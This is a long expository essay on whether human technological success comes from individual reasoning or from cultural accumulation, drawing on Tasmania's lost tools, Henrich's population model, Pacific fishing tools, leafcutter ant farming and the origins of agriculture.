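Boyd and colleagues describe three ways out of this trap. People can work things out when that is easy and copy only when it is hard. They can improve what they copy, so that the next person starts from a better design. Or they can copy whoever does best. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours, you might copy its thickness, taper and the way the sinew is plaited. Your bow improves even if only the plaiting matters, and you don't need to know why.

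In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) reject what they call the "myth of the heroic brain", the idea that innovation comes from the raw power of individual minds. People have often made the same invention independently, as with calculus and the telephone, which suggests that the ingredients were already in circulation. They also cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940. People with the same surname patented more in counties with a wider mix of surnames, which the researchers used as a rough measure of mixed backgrounds.

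Henrich and Muthukrishna say that culture makes people smarter, meaning better at solving the problems they face in their society. Counting systems and fractions make people smarter in this sense. But this definition is broader than intelligence as an ability separate from what someone has been taught, and culture could improve problem solving without changing that ability.

### The cognitive niche

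Pinker's *The cognitive niche* starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it. Plants evolve poisons, and prey animals evolve speed or armour. The animals that eat them usually have to evolve a response, which takes many generations. Humans can work one out in a single lifetime, such as a trap, a poisoned weapon or a way of soaking the toxins out of a root. This gives humans a great advantage, because the plants and animals they eat can only evolve defences slowly.

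In Pinker's account, reasoning about cause and effect, co-operation with non-relatives, and language evolved together because each makes the others more useful. A discovery is more valuable if the person who made it can explain it to allies, and co-operation is easier when people have something valuable to trade. Knowledge is especially good for trade, because someone who teaches you to fish still knows how to fish. Pinker suggests that hominins were well placed to evolve these abilities because they already had grasping hands, walked upright, ate a varied diet that included meat, and lived in groups.

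For example, Pinker quotes an account of Yanomamö people in the Amazon hunting an armadillo. They light a slow-burning piece of termite nest at the mouth of its burrow, and the smoke reveals the other exits, which they block. Then they listen at the ground for movement and dig. Once, after several failed attempts, a hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

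In Pinker's account, people build on one another's discoveries, and a species with these abilities will naturally accumulate knowledge. He therefore does not claim that one clever person could invent a whole way of life. He also sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

### Where the accounts conflict

Both accounts hold that humans accumulate knowledge over generations and that the Inuit can live in the Arctic mainly because of what they have learned. Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, and Richerson and Boyd describe the ape ancestor of humans as already highly intelligent. The accounts differ on what turned that intelligence into an ever-growing body of knowledge.

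Pinker argues that improvements mostly come from people who understand a problem well enough to design a solution. Boyd and colleagues argue that they can also come from small changes, lucky accidents and copying successful people, with little understanding. Their example is the kayak keel. In 1824 a Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to steady a kayak enough to fire a gun from it, so he fastened a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they worked. Luck clearly helped, but Reimer had identified the problem and reasoned from a rudder to a possible solution, so the example also supports Pinker's view.

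The accounts also differ on why larger brains evolved. Pinker argues that reasoning, co-operation and language each made the others more useful. Boyd and colleagues suggest that a growing store of knowledge favoured brains that were better at learning and storing it. Pinker proposes testing his account by looking for signs of natural selection on genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour. But Boyd and colleagues would expect selection on many of the same genes, so finding it would not settle the dispute.

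Rogers's result counts against only one version of Pinker's view, that sharing the effort of making discoveries is enough to make a population better off. Pinker also says that people build on what they learn, which Boyd and colleagues describe as one way that learning from others can benefit a population.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 the anthropologist Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, tested whether a device can improve without its makers understanding it better. They asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by moving weights along its four spokes. Each person had five attempts and saw the previous person's last two designs and how fast each had rolled. The best design balances two effects. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to turn, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start.

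The wheels became faster along the chains and approached the highest speed the device allowed. The researchers tested each person's understanding by asking which of two wheels would roll faster. People at the end of the chains did no better than those at the start. In another version of the experiment, people could also pass on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels improve faster. Most theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who inherited one tended to explore fewer designs.

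The experiment shows that people can improve a device without understanding it better, at least when the device is simple. The wheel was easy to improve by trial and error because it had only a few moving parts and participants learned its speed immediately. Someone who builds a kayak badly, by contrast, may not discover the mistake until a storm.

François Osiurak and colleagues, who think that technical reasoning drives the growth of technology, found in similar experiments that people with better technical reasoning tended to make larger improvements. Both results can be true, because a chain can make progress while its average understanding stays the same, and good reasoners can still contribute more of that progress. Someone who notices that moving one weight inwards helped, and then tries moving another, is reasoning about causes even without a correct theory of the wheel.

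Field research supports Boyd and colleagues' claim that people can make and use an excellent tool without fully understanding it. Hadza hunters in Tanzania depend on powerful, well-designed bows but don't understand some aspects of how the bows work, as Boyd explains in an article for Becoming Human. This evidence can't show how much the people who first improved the bow understood.

### What stranded adults can show

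An obvious objection to the explorer cases is that the men lacked time and experience, not intelligence. Henrich and McElreath count seven months in the desert before Burke's party ran out of supplies, but the men spent most of that time travelling with food. They gathered nardoo for only about six weeks, when they were already weak. Edwin Welch, a member of the search party who found King, quoted an experienced bushman as saying that no bushman would starve in such country. In *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek*, Welch agreed and attributed King's failure to weakness and, above all, inexperience.

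This reply concedes much of the argument, because a bushman's experience is also knowledge. It matters whether one person could acquire that knowledge alone. Franklin's men had about two years and still failed, which is stronger evidence than the six weeks at Cooper Creek. But Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had a handful, so knowledge was not the only difference. Boyd and colleagues call King William Island rich in animals, but they describe the region as harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards.

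The cases are also a biased sample, because expeditions become famous when they end in disaster and we hear less about newcomers who managed. Leadership varied too. Australian Book Review names John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory as strong, organised leaders of Australian expeditions, and says Burke was not one.

The first people to enter a new region had no locals to learn from, yet humans had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Unlike the explorers, they probably moved gradually, as families, bringing knowledge from similar places nearby, and had many generations to adapt. They must have solved new problems by reasoning, luck or copying whoever did best. Cases of stranded adults can't show which, because those adults had only a few months or years.

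The explorers show that a human brain, good hands and a long childhood elsewhere are not enough to live well in an unfamiliar place. Amundsen had all of these too, and what he learned from local people seems to have made the difference. Lack of knowledge was therefore probably what limited modern adults in a strange land. Chimpanzees are limited by something else, or by something else as well. As Boyd and colleagues point out, chimpanzees brought up among people do not become human, although they have plenty of people to learn from. A few months with the Netsilik would not have taught a chimpanzee to hunt seals, so Amundsen's success also depended on abilities that chimpanzees lack.

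## Tasmania and the Pacific islands: whether technology depends on the number of people

Amundsen could learn to hunt seals because the Netsilik had passed that knowledge down for centuries. Some other communities seem to have lost skills their ancestors had, and one explanation is that too few people were left to keep them going. Islands are a good place to test this idea because people on different islands have much the same brains, hands and childhoods, so something else must explain why some have far more elaborate tools than others. But islands also differ in climate, food and history, so it is hard to tell how much the number of people matters.

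### What Tasmanians stopped making

People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land between the two and left a strait 200 kilometres wide. Tasmanians then lived in isolation until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that this isolation led Tasmanians to lose useful technologies. They made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools at all. Fish bones disappeared at around the same time, although fish may once have supplied a fifth of the meat people ate. Europeans found Tasmanians wearing wallaby skins over their shoulders, and saw no fishhooks,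 nets, spear-throwers or boomerangs. Henrich counts about 24 kinds of tool in Tasmania, compared with hundreds on the mainland.

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced the figure of hundreds to a rough combined total for several mainland peoples. They compared tools for getting food in the five Aboriginal populations with systematic records:

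| People | Home | Tools | Parts in all the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | Central Australian desert | 16 | 42 |
| Pitapita | Inland Queensland | 15 | 63 |
| Groote Eylandt | Island close to the northern coast | 13 | 32 |
| Tasmanians | Island, isolated for about 10,000 years | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | Islands off the northern coast, with little outside contact | 11 | 14 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but were not outliers. That is fair for the number of tools, but the number of parts fits Henrich's view better, because the two most isolated peoples had less than half as many parts as any of the others. Still, five populations are too few to show that isolation was the reason.

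Bone points are the only tools that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and they were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. A population large enough to remember how to build canoes should also have been able to remember how to sharpen bones. Collard and colleagues suggest that people no longer needed the points, which they may have used for making clothes.

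The evidence about fishing is also uncertain. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in later layers, after the fish bones stop. Some historical records suggest that some Tasmanians ate fish when Europeans arrived. Even if people did give up fishing, that may have been sensible on an island with plenty of seals and shellfish.

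Henrich doubts that choices like this can explain the whole pattern, because people in similar places chose differently. The Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America, also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. They had bows, nets, barbed spears and canoes of sewn bark. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools, including four made only for that purpose. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger populations to the north.

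Some Pacific islanders also seem to have lost skills. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that people in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, could no longer build seagoing canoes, although they had the materials. Their bamboo catamarans were useless for fishing. People in the nearby Banks Islands had also stopped building canoes, but were relearning how by the mid-nineteenth century. Henrich acknowledges that Rivers's evidence is not detailed enough to show why the skills disappeared.

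### How a small population could lose a skill

Henrich's model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. People differ in their skill at a craft, such as making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most do worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. A larger population is more likely to include someone who does better.

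The model uses three quantities:

- N is the number of people who learn from one another.
- α (alpha) is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert. It is large for crafts that are hard to copy.
- β (beta) is how much learners' results vary. It is large when people who watch the same expert come away with very different techniques.

Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The average change in skill from one generation to the next then follows in three steps:

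1. The best of N people is, on average, β × ln(N) better than the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. People who copy the best person end up, on average, α − 0.577β worse than that person. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve.
3. The average change in skill is the first amount minus the second:

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln(N))

Skill improves if this is positive and declines if it is negative. It is zero at the critical population:

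N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β therefore measures how hard a craft is to keep. The critical population is e^6.423, or about 620 learners, at a ratio of 7 and about 4,550 at a ratio of 9. The table shows how skill changes, in units of β, if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

| α/β | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
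|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 620 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

The harder craft, with a ratio of 8, improves in the larger population and declines in the smaller one, while the easier craft improves in both. Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Only adults of one sex would have learned a typical craft, which leaves 800 to 1,000 learners. The model can therefore explain why Tasmanians' stone tools became finer while other tools disappeared.

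Nobody has measured α or β for any of these crafts, so the model can fit almost any loss if we assume that the lost skill was hard to copy. Bone points are a problem for Henrich because we can judge without the model how hard they were to make, and they seem to have been easy.

### Whether people copy the best

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people in small societies do not generally learn from the best person available. Many field studies find that children learn mostly from their parents. In computer simulations, the link between population size and skill disappeared when everyone copied a parent or when everyone copied the most common behaviour. When people copied someone at random, the link appeared only for some population sizes.

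Henrich had calculated that if some people copy the best performer and the rest copy their parents, change is slower but the critical population stays the same. So the model requires only that some people seek out experts. Henrich and a colleague found that Fijian villagers prefer to learn from successful people about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Hunter-gatherers in Siberia first learn from their parents and then improve by methods that vary from one skill to another.

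Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model leaves out practice. A community that loses its best net-makers could spend more time learning to make nets, or carry on with slightly worse ones. If a village's daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90 with worse nets, it may still do better than with hand lines, and it may have fewer people to feed.

According to *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), the model works only if some people are implausibly skilled. In the example with a ratio of 7, the best of 620 people has to be about five standard deviations above the average. The tallest of 620 men is usually only about three standard deviations above average height, and a man five standard deviations above it would be more than 2.1 metres tall. Skill may be distributed more unevenly than height, but nobody has shown that it is distributed as unevenly as the model requires.

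### Fishing tools in the Pacific

In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools that ten Pacific island peoples used at the time of early contact with Europeans. They counted the kinds of tool and the parts in each. For example, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16, according to the writer Matt Ridley.

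Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts. Malekula, in Vanuatu, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, averaging about three parts each. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds, averaging nearly seven parts. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had about 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tool. The pattern held when Kline and Boyd allowed for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each people and for the risk of food running short.

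Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding peoples from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools for getting food and 39 per cent of the variation in their total number of parts. Rainfall and temperature made no detectable difference.

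Neither study shows whether large populations or complex tools came first. Better fishing and farming tools feed more people, so the tools may have made these populations large. Larger societies also tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, and neither study accounted for them. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialists could make tools more complex because someone who makes only one kind of thing gets more practice, a reason unrelated to Henrich's model.

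### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment by Derex and colleagues in which 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over several rounds and could learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, made improvements more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

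Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Other experiments have also given conflicting results. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, tested 80 people and found that larger groups helped them solve jigsaw puzzles. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper aeroplanes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. The planes flew further over time only when people saw one other person's work, and even then they improved no more than the planes of people who worked alone. People who saw several planes may have had too much to remember.

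These experiments can't settle the dispute about Tasmania, because their largest groups were far smaller than the populations in Henrich's model and the tasks took hours rather than years to learn. They show that having more people to copy can help, but only if learners can tell which people to copy and can remember what those people did.

### Why hunter-gatherers look different

Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers, and among hunter-gatherers the link between population and tools is much weaker. Collard and colleagues reviewed eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Two supported population size, Kline and Boyd's and the one on 40 farming and herding peoples, and both covered people who produced their own food. The other six did not support it, and all of them covered hunter-gatherers.

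In most of those six, the best predictor was environmental risk, the chance that food will run out. People have more reason to make specialised tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation, and specialised tools tend to have more parts. This pattern appeared in a sample of 20 peoples from around the world and in another of 49. Among 85 peoples in western North America, risk also predicted the total number of objects and techniques, while population size did not. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* adds that Inuit groups of only a few hundred people in Greenland made complex tools.

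One of the six studies examined an apparent loss of skill. Between about 950 and 700 years ago, people on the central coast of California switched from nets to hooks and lines, which catch less food for the time spent. Population density had fallen, as Henrich's model would require. But the switch was quick and the hooks were a new design, whereas a population slowly forgetting how to use nets should have drifted back to an older, simpler method. Codding and Jones concluded that net fishing, which needs several people to co-operate, was no longer worth the effort.

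The risk of failing to find food may explain Tasmania's simple tools less well. According to Henrich, hunter-gatherers in temperate places usually have more complex tools than those in the tropics, yet Tasmanians' tools were about as simple as those of the tropical Tiwi. Tasmania's seals and shellfish may have made finding food there unusually safe, but someone would have to measure that risk to know.

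Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, defended the population models against Vaesen and colleagues and cited other evidence that population size matters, including a study of how fast languages change. Supporters of the models also object to how the hunter-gatherer studies counted people. The model's N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be much larger than a single named group if its members often visit neighbouring groups.

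Collard and colleagues reply that the studies of farmers used the same kind of estimate and did find an effect. They add that hunter-gatherers in richer environments have simpler tools but denser populations, so better estimates would support the model only if they showed denser populations where food is scarcer. This second reply assumes that the densest populations also have the widest contacts. People in poor environments may have wider contacts, because they have good reason to keep friends in distant places who can help when food runs short.

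The difference between farmers and hunter-gatherers may have other causes. Small groups may share information more freely, which would make up for their size. Or population may matter only above some threshold. The largest hunter-gatherer group in the sample of 20 peoples had about 12,000 members, and many of the farming peoples were much larger. If there is such a threshold, population growth could have sped up technology after farming began but could not have made people start farming.

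### Linked bands and specialists

Migliano and Vinicius argue that how people are connected matters as well as how many there are. Hunter-gatherers live in small camps, but families move between camps every 16 days on average. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, whereas a hunter-gatherer may see over 300. Female chimpanzees seem to carry toolsets between groups, but they usually move only once and start with low rank in their new group.

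Some hunter-gatherers keep up friendships over long distances. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, also known as the !Kung, a person may have up to 15 gift-exchange partners, some as far as 160 kilometres away. These partners often live in different environments, so visitors see tools and skills they would not find at home. About 70 per cent of people's possessions came through such exchanges.

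Simulations suggest why this arrangement might work better than one large group or many isolated ones. In a fully connected population, a good technique spreads to everyone, but its rivals disappear, leaving less to combine. Isolated groups keep different techniques, but each can easily lose what it knows. Camps with some movement between them avoid both problems. In a simulation based on the real social networks of two hunter-gatherer peoples, the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of Central Africa, these connections sped up the discovery of new combinations. Two populations of the same size could therefore develop technology at different speeds, depending on how their groups are connected.

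People also divide knowledge among themselves. Members of one BaYaka population together knew 32 medicinal plants, but nobody knew all 32. Some hunter-gatherers specialise as elephant hunters, honey gatherers or healers. Migliano and Vinicius think that hominins at some point accumulated more knowledge than one person could master, and then came to depend on one another's specialities.

Specialisation is awkward for Henrich's model, because it reduces the number of people learning each craft. If a society has only 20 blacksmiths, the model predicts that their skill will decline unless the ratio α/β is below about 3.6. Yet societies with specialists make the most complex things. Specialists probably make up for their small numbers with long practice and close teaching. The model can include these only by assuming that specialists copy more accurately. Population size still matters, because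 a larger population can support more kinds of specialist.

Migliano and Vinicius rely on observations of living hunter-gatherers and on simulations, so their account has less support as a history of how these networks evolved. It explains the gap between people and chimpanzees better than the differences among people. The Hadza have 39 kinds of tool with 92 parts, while the chimpanzees of the Taï forest in West Africa have 16 kinds with 30 parts, and a single Hadza arrow can combine up to nine materials. But although Hadza men and women move between camps, trade and visit widely, the scrap metal that circulates among them was smelted by other people.

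## Farming by ants and by people

Some other species also live in large populations whose members specialise in different jobs. A single nest of leafcutter ants can hold 7 million ants, according to Science News' *Insects’ extreme farming methods offer us lessons to learn*, and they live on a crop they grow themselves. Ants have farmed for tens of millions of years without developing any other technology. People of roughly modern form have existed for about 300,000 years but have farmed for only the last 12,000. Complex social organisation can therefore arise with little individual intelligence, and intelligent people can live without farms for hundreds of thousands of years.

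### How ants farm

Leafcutter ants carry pieces of leaf back to the nest and feed them to a fungus, which they then eat. Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine (2021), in *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects*, call this agriculture because the ants grow the fungus on a large scale and depend on it for food. Schultz and colleagues count at least 20 separate origins of agriculture in animals other than humans, including at least 15 in insects such as termites and beetles.

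In 2024 Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues compared genes from 276 species of ant and 475 species of fungus in *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*. They concluded that ants began farming about 66 million years ago, when an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs. Dust and smoke blocked the sunlight, so plants struggled, but fungi had plenty of dead matter to live on. An earlier genetic study, *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis*, put the origin at 55 to 60 million years ago. Its margin of error ran from 44 to 72 million, so the two dates are compatible.

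At first the ants only helped the fungus spread and defended it from other animals. About 27 million years ago, part of South America became drier, and one population of the fungus could survive there only in the ants' nests. That population became fully domesticated, meaning it could no longer live without the ants. Leafcutter ants appeared about 15 million years ago.

| | Fungus-farming ants | People |
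|---|---|---|
| Farming began | About 66 million years ago | About 12,000 years ago |
| Separate origins | Probably one | 14 to 23 |
| Time to a fully domesticated crop | About 39 million years | A few thousand years |
| Crops | One strain of fungus in each leafcutter nest | Many, and increasing |
| How improvements pass on | Mainly through genes | Mainly through learning |

No ant needs to understand how the farm works. Workers of different sizes do different jobs, and the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson called the result "civilization by instinct". *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, an essay by an economist, compares the ants' social organization with the change that grain farming brought to human societies, in which individuals became parts of a larger economic whole.

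Two groups of biologists and anthropologists who met at the Santa Fe Institute drew up a list of conditions that agriculture probably needs:

- The future farmers eat many kinds of food and bring it back to a central place.
- They live alongside a species that is easy to domesticate.
- They are highly social and can pass information between generations.
- Useful mutations or inventions spread quickly.
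- The climate is fairly stable.

If ants are a fair guide, farming does not require intelligence, although it took a very long time to develop without it.

### Ants and people solve the same puzzle

An ant colony can also solve problems that almost no single ant can. Ants and people are the only animals that regularly co-operate to carry loads much larger than themselves, so Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave both the same carrying task at different sizes in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. The solvers had to move a T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. Pushing the long end of the T through the first slit doesn't work, though it looks like the right start.

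The ants were about 3 millimetres long and worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. They pulled the load towards their nest because the load smelled of food. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26, and pulled on handles that measured force. Some human groups could talk, while others had to stay silent and wear masks and sunglasses so that they could communicate only by pulling, much as the ants did.

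The table's success rates come from Marco Giancotti's blog post *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, and some are estimates from the paper's chart. The ants' rates count any eventual success, while the human rates count only solutions in fewer than 13 attempts.

| Solvers | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very rarely |
| About seven ants | About half the time |
| About 80 ants | Always |
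| Single people | About 60 per cent |
| Silent groups of people | About 17 per cent |
| Groups of people who could talk | About 75 per cent |

Dreyer and colleagues explained the ants' success with a simulation based on two simple rules. An ant that has just gripped the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds, it starts to pull whichever way the load is already moving. When 80 ants follow these rules, no single ant can change the load's direction. The group therefore keeps going the same way without any ant remembering the direction, and the load slides along a wall until it reaches a gap.

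The silent groups of people quickly settled on the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. Groups that could talk did about as well as their average member would have done alone, but worse than their best member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. People still did better than ants on average. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does.

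Good organisation can therefore make up for some lack of individual intelligence, at least when simple rules suit the problem. The researchers assume that the ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the maze, so a maze where sliding along walls didn't work would probably defeat them, while people can change their approach. The experiment also didn't let groups pass solutions on to later groups, so it can't show what human groups gain from accumulated knowledge.

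### Why ant farming led no further

Ants improve their farming mostly through genetic changes in themselves and the fungus they grow, which take many generations to spread by natural selection. People, however, can adopt a neighbour's better seed or plough within a season.

As with bumblebees, a new leafcutter colony can learn little from an old one. A young queen leaves her nest with some of her mother's fungus in her mouth and founds the colony alone. The colony inherits her genes and the fungus, but no experienced workers.

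Specialising on one crop has also limited the ants. Several strains in one nest would compete, and the winners might not be the strains that feed ants best. Mueller, Scott and colleagues (2010), in *Monoculture of Leafcutter Ant Gardens*, list avoiding this competition as an advantage of growing a single strain, although a variety of strains might give better nutrition and more protection from disease. Human farming became more varied. In their chapter of the 2021 book, Fuller and Denham describe rice farmers in the Yangtze basin who may have started with one crop, and whose descendants added melons, peaches, soybeans and water chestnuts.

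Ants are also too small to carry a large brain, as Wilson's argument about body size implies, or to tend a fire.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, use cases like the ants' farming to question what many researchers have said makes human culture special, which is that only human culture is cumulative or that only people copy accurately enough. They compared human culture with animal traditions, with inherited chemical marks that alter how genes work, and with *parental effects*, the influence that parents have on their young by means other than genes. The fungus that a queen ant takes from her mother is an example of a parental effect. Ants have passed it on accurately for millions of years, and the changes that accumulated have made it genetically different from wild fungus.

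Morgan and Feldman conclude that cumulative change and accurate transmission are not unique to people. After considering seven other explanations of what sets human culture apart, they settled on *open-endedness*. Animal traditions and parental effects accumulate changes for a while and then reach limits, whereas human culture can apparently keep accumulating them without end.

They suggest that the difference lies in how people think about sequences of actions. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives the example of making breakfast for his children. He collects the pots, adds the ingredients, cooks them and serves the meal, and each step has smaller steps inside it. An animal that can't plan goals within goals can perform only fairly short sequences, which limits what its traditions can become.

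Sequence length could matter a great deal, because an animal that knows ten actions can combine them into 1,000 sequences of three steps but 10 billion sequences of ten. Most of these would be useless, but a species limited to three steps would soon have tried all of its useful ones, while one that could keep lengthening its sequences would always have more to try.

Researchers disagree about whether animals have cumulative culture. According to *The transition from animal to human culture*, animal traditions persist but generally do not improve. Much of the dispute, as with pigeons' flight routes, is about what should count as cumulative culture. Both sides agree that human culture is open-ended.

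Open-endedness does more to describe the difference between people and other animals than to explain it. Ants have farmed for 66 million years without producing engines, but their farming did move from gathering wild fungus to feeding a domesticated one with fresh leaves, so it is hard to tell whether it has stopped changing or is changing very slowly. The idea about goals within goals is more specific, and would gain support if animals that could learn long sequences one step at a time failed to build new ones by nesting one sequence inside another.

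A culture can also get stuck perfecting one solution. In the model in *Escaping optimization traps* (Winters, 2019), cultures escape this trap only if they take on new problems quickly enough that the best solution keeps changing. Leafcutter ants, which grow one strain of fungus per nest, look like a good example of the trap. But human toolmaking also changed little for very long periods, so open-endedness can't fully explain farms.

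### Why farming began when it did

People developed farming independently in at least 14 places, and perhaps as many as 23, including Southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico and West Africa. The earliest farmers started soon after the last ice age ended about 12,000 years ago, and people in some other regions started thousands of years later.

This timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and something probably changed in many places at once. Suppose seven of these regions had been inhabited for 45,000 years, and farming was equally likely to begin at any time in that period. The chance that it would begin in all seven during the last 12,000 years is (12/45)^7, or about one in 10,000.

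Climate is the leading candidate for why people did not farm earlier. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and the archaeologist Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The climate was dry and could change sharply within a few decades, so a community that depended on one set of crops would have risked starving when conditions changed. The air also held less carbon dioxide, which plants such as wheat need to grow quickly. Its concentration was around 190 parts per million at the coldest point, compared with about 260 soon after the ice age.

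Another possible explanation is that hunter-gatherers became more numerous, ran short of game and turned to plants that take more work. Richerson and colleagues replied that populations grow too quickly for this to explain when farming began. A population that grows by 0.5 per cent a year becomes a hundred times larger in about 920 years, so people would have filled good land and run short of food many times before the ice age ended. They argued that farming was held back after the climate improved by how slowly people invented new techniques and new ways of organising themselves.

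Population could still have mattered by setting how many people learn from each other, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania. A poor climate supports fewer people, so it may have slowed the growth of knowledge as well as making crops unreliable. This makes the climate and population explanations hard to separate.

Some of the knowledge farming requires is much older than farming. People beside the Sea of Galilee were gathering and grinding wild barley and wheat about 23,000 years ago. They knew which plants were worth eating and how to make them edible, but another 11,000 years passed before anyone in the region depended on crops.

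### Whether people are barely intelligent enough

Another explanation for the delay is that people only recently became intelligent enough. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a related remark, which a 2012 post on LessWrong, *How minimal is our intelligence?*, examines. If a less intelligent species could have built civilisation, it would have done so earlier, and we would now face the same problems with less intelligence. The argument has three steps:

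1. The intelligence of our ancestors rose slowly, over millions of years.
2. Once a population is intelligent enough for civilisation, it builds one within a few thousand years, which gives evolution little time to raise its intelligence any further.
3. The first people to build a civilisation should therefore be only slightly more intelligent than the minimum.

The weak point is the second step, which assumes that intelligence was the limiting factor. If people had to wait for a better climate, their intelligence could have passed the minimum long before, and we can't tell how far above it they were. Observer selection doesn't help us tell, because any species asking this question must have passed the minimum, whether narrowly or easily.

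People in New Guinea started farming independently by about 7,000 years ago. Their ancestors had been largely separate from those of the first farmers in Southwest Asia for at least 45,000 years. Unless the two populations separately evolved the intelligence needed for farming, they inherited it from common ancestors, and people had it for more than 30,000 years before anyone farmed. The ice age could explain the delay.

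It can't account for everything, because our species was also alive during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, and is not known to have farmed then. The explanation in the LessWrong post is diet. The human brain needs a fatty acid called DHA, which people at first got largely from fish. According to the post, a gene that let them make enough of it from other foods appeared only about 80,000 years ago, and until then they could not leave the wetter parts of Africa for the region where wheat and barley grew wild.

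This explanation has a problem, because fossils show that our species was already living in what is now Israel around 100,000 years ago. It also doesn't explain why nobody farmed in Africa, where people later domesticated sorghum and pearl millet.

The minimum-intelligence argument could therefore still hold for the earlier warm period. Human brains were already about as large as ours, but skulls became as round as modern ones only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, which may reflect changes in how the brain was organised. Nobody knows whether any such changes made people more intelligent. Poor food or disease could also have kept people's intelligence below what their genes allowed. But people then were few and had simpler tools, so a shortage of accumulated knowledge could explain the absence of farms just as well.

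Intelligence may also have changed after farming began. Geneticists who compared ancient and modern DNA from western Eurasia found that variants now linked to higher test scores became more common there over the past 10,000 years. But these links come from living people, and it is unclear how well they apply to ancient farmers. Any such change in intelligence also came after people started farming, so it can't explain why they started.

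### From farms to cities and engines

People farmed for thousands of years before they could support cities. The LessWrong post stresses storage, because a city needs food that will last through several bad harvests. People in Southwest Asia stored grain in crude stone pits by about 9500 BCE. By 6000 BCE they were using raised buildings and sealed pots that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. Ur, in what is now Iraq, was still a trading village 2,000 years later, and became the centre of a city-state by about 3000 BCE. Cities later arose in the Americas, where people had no contact with those of Iraq.

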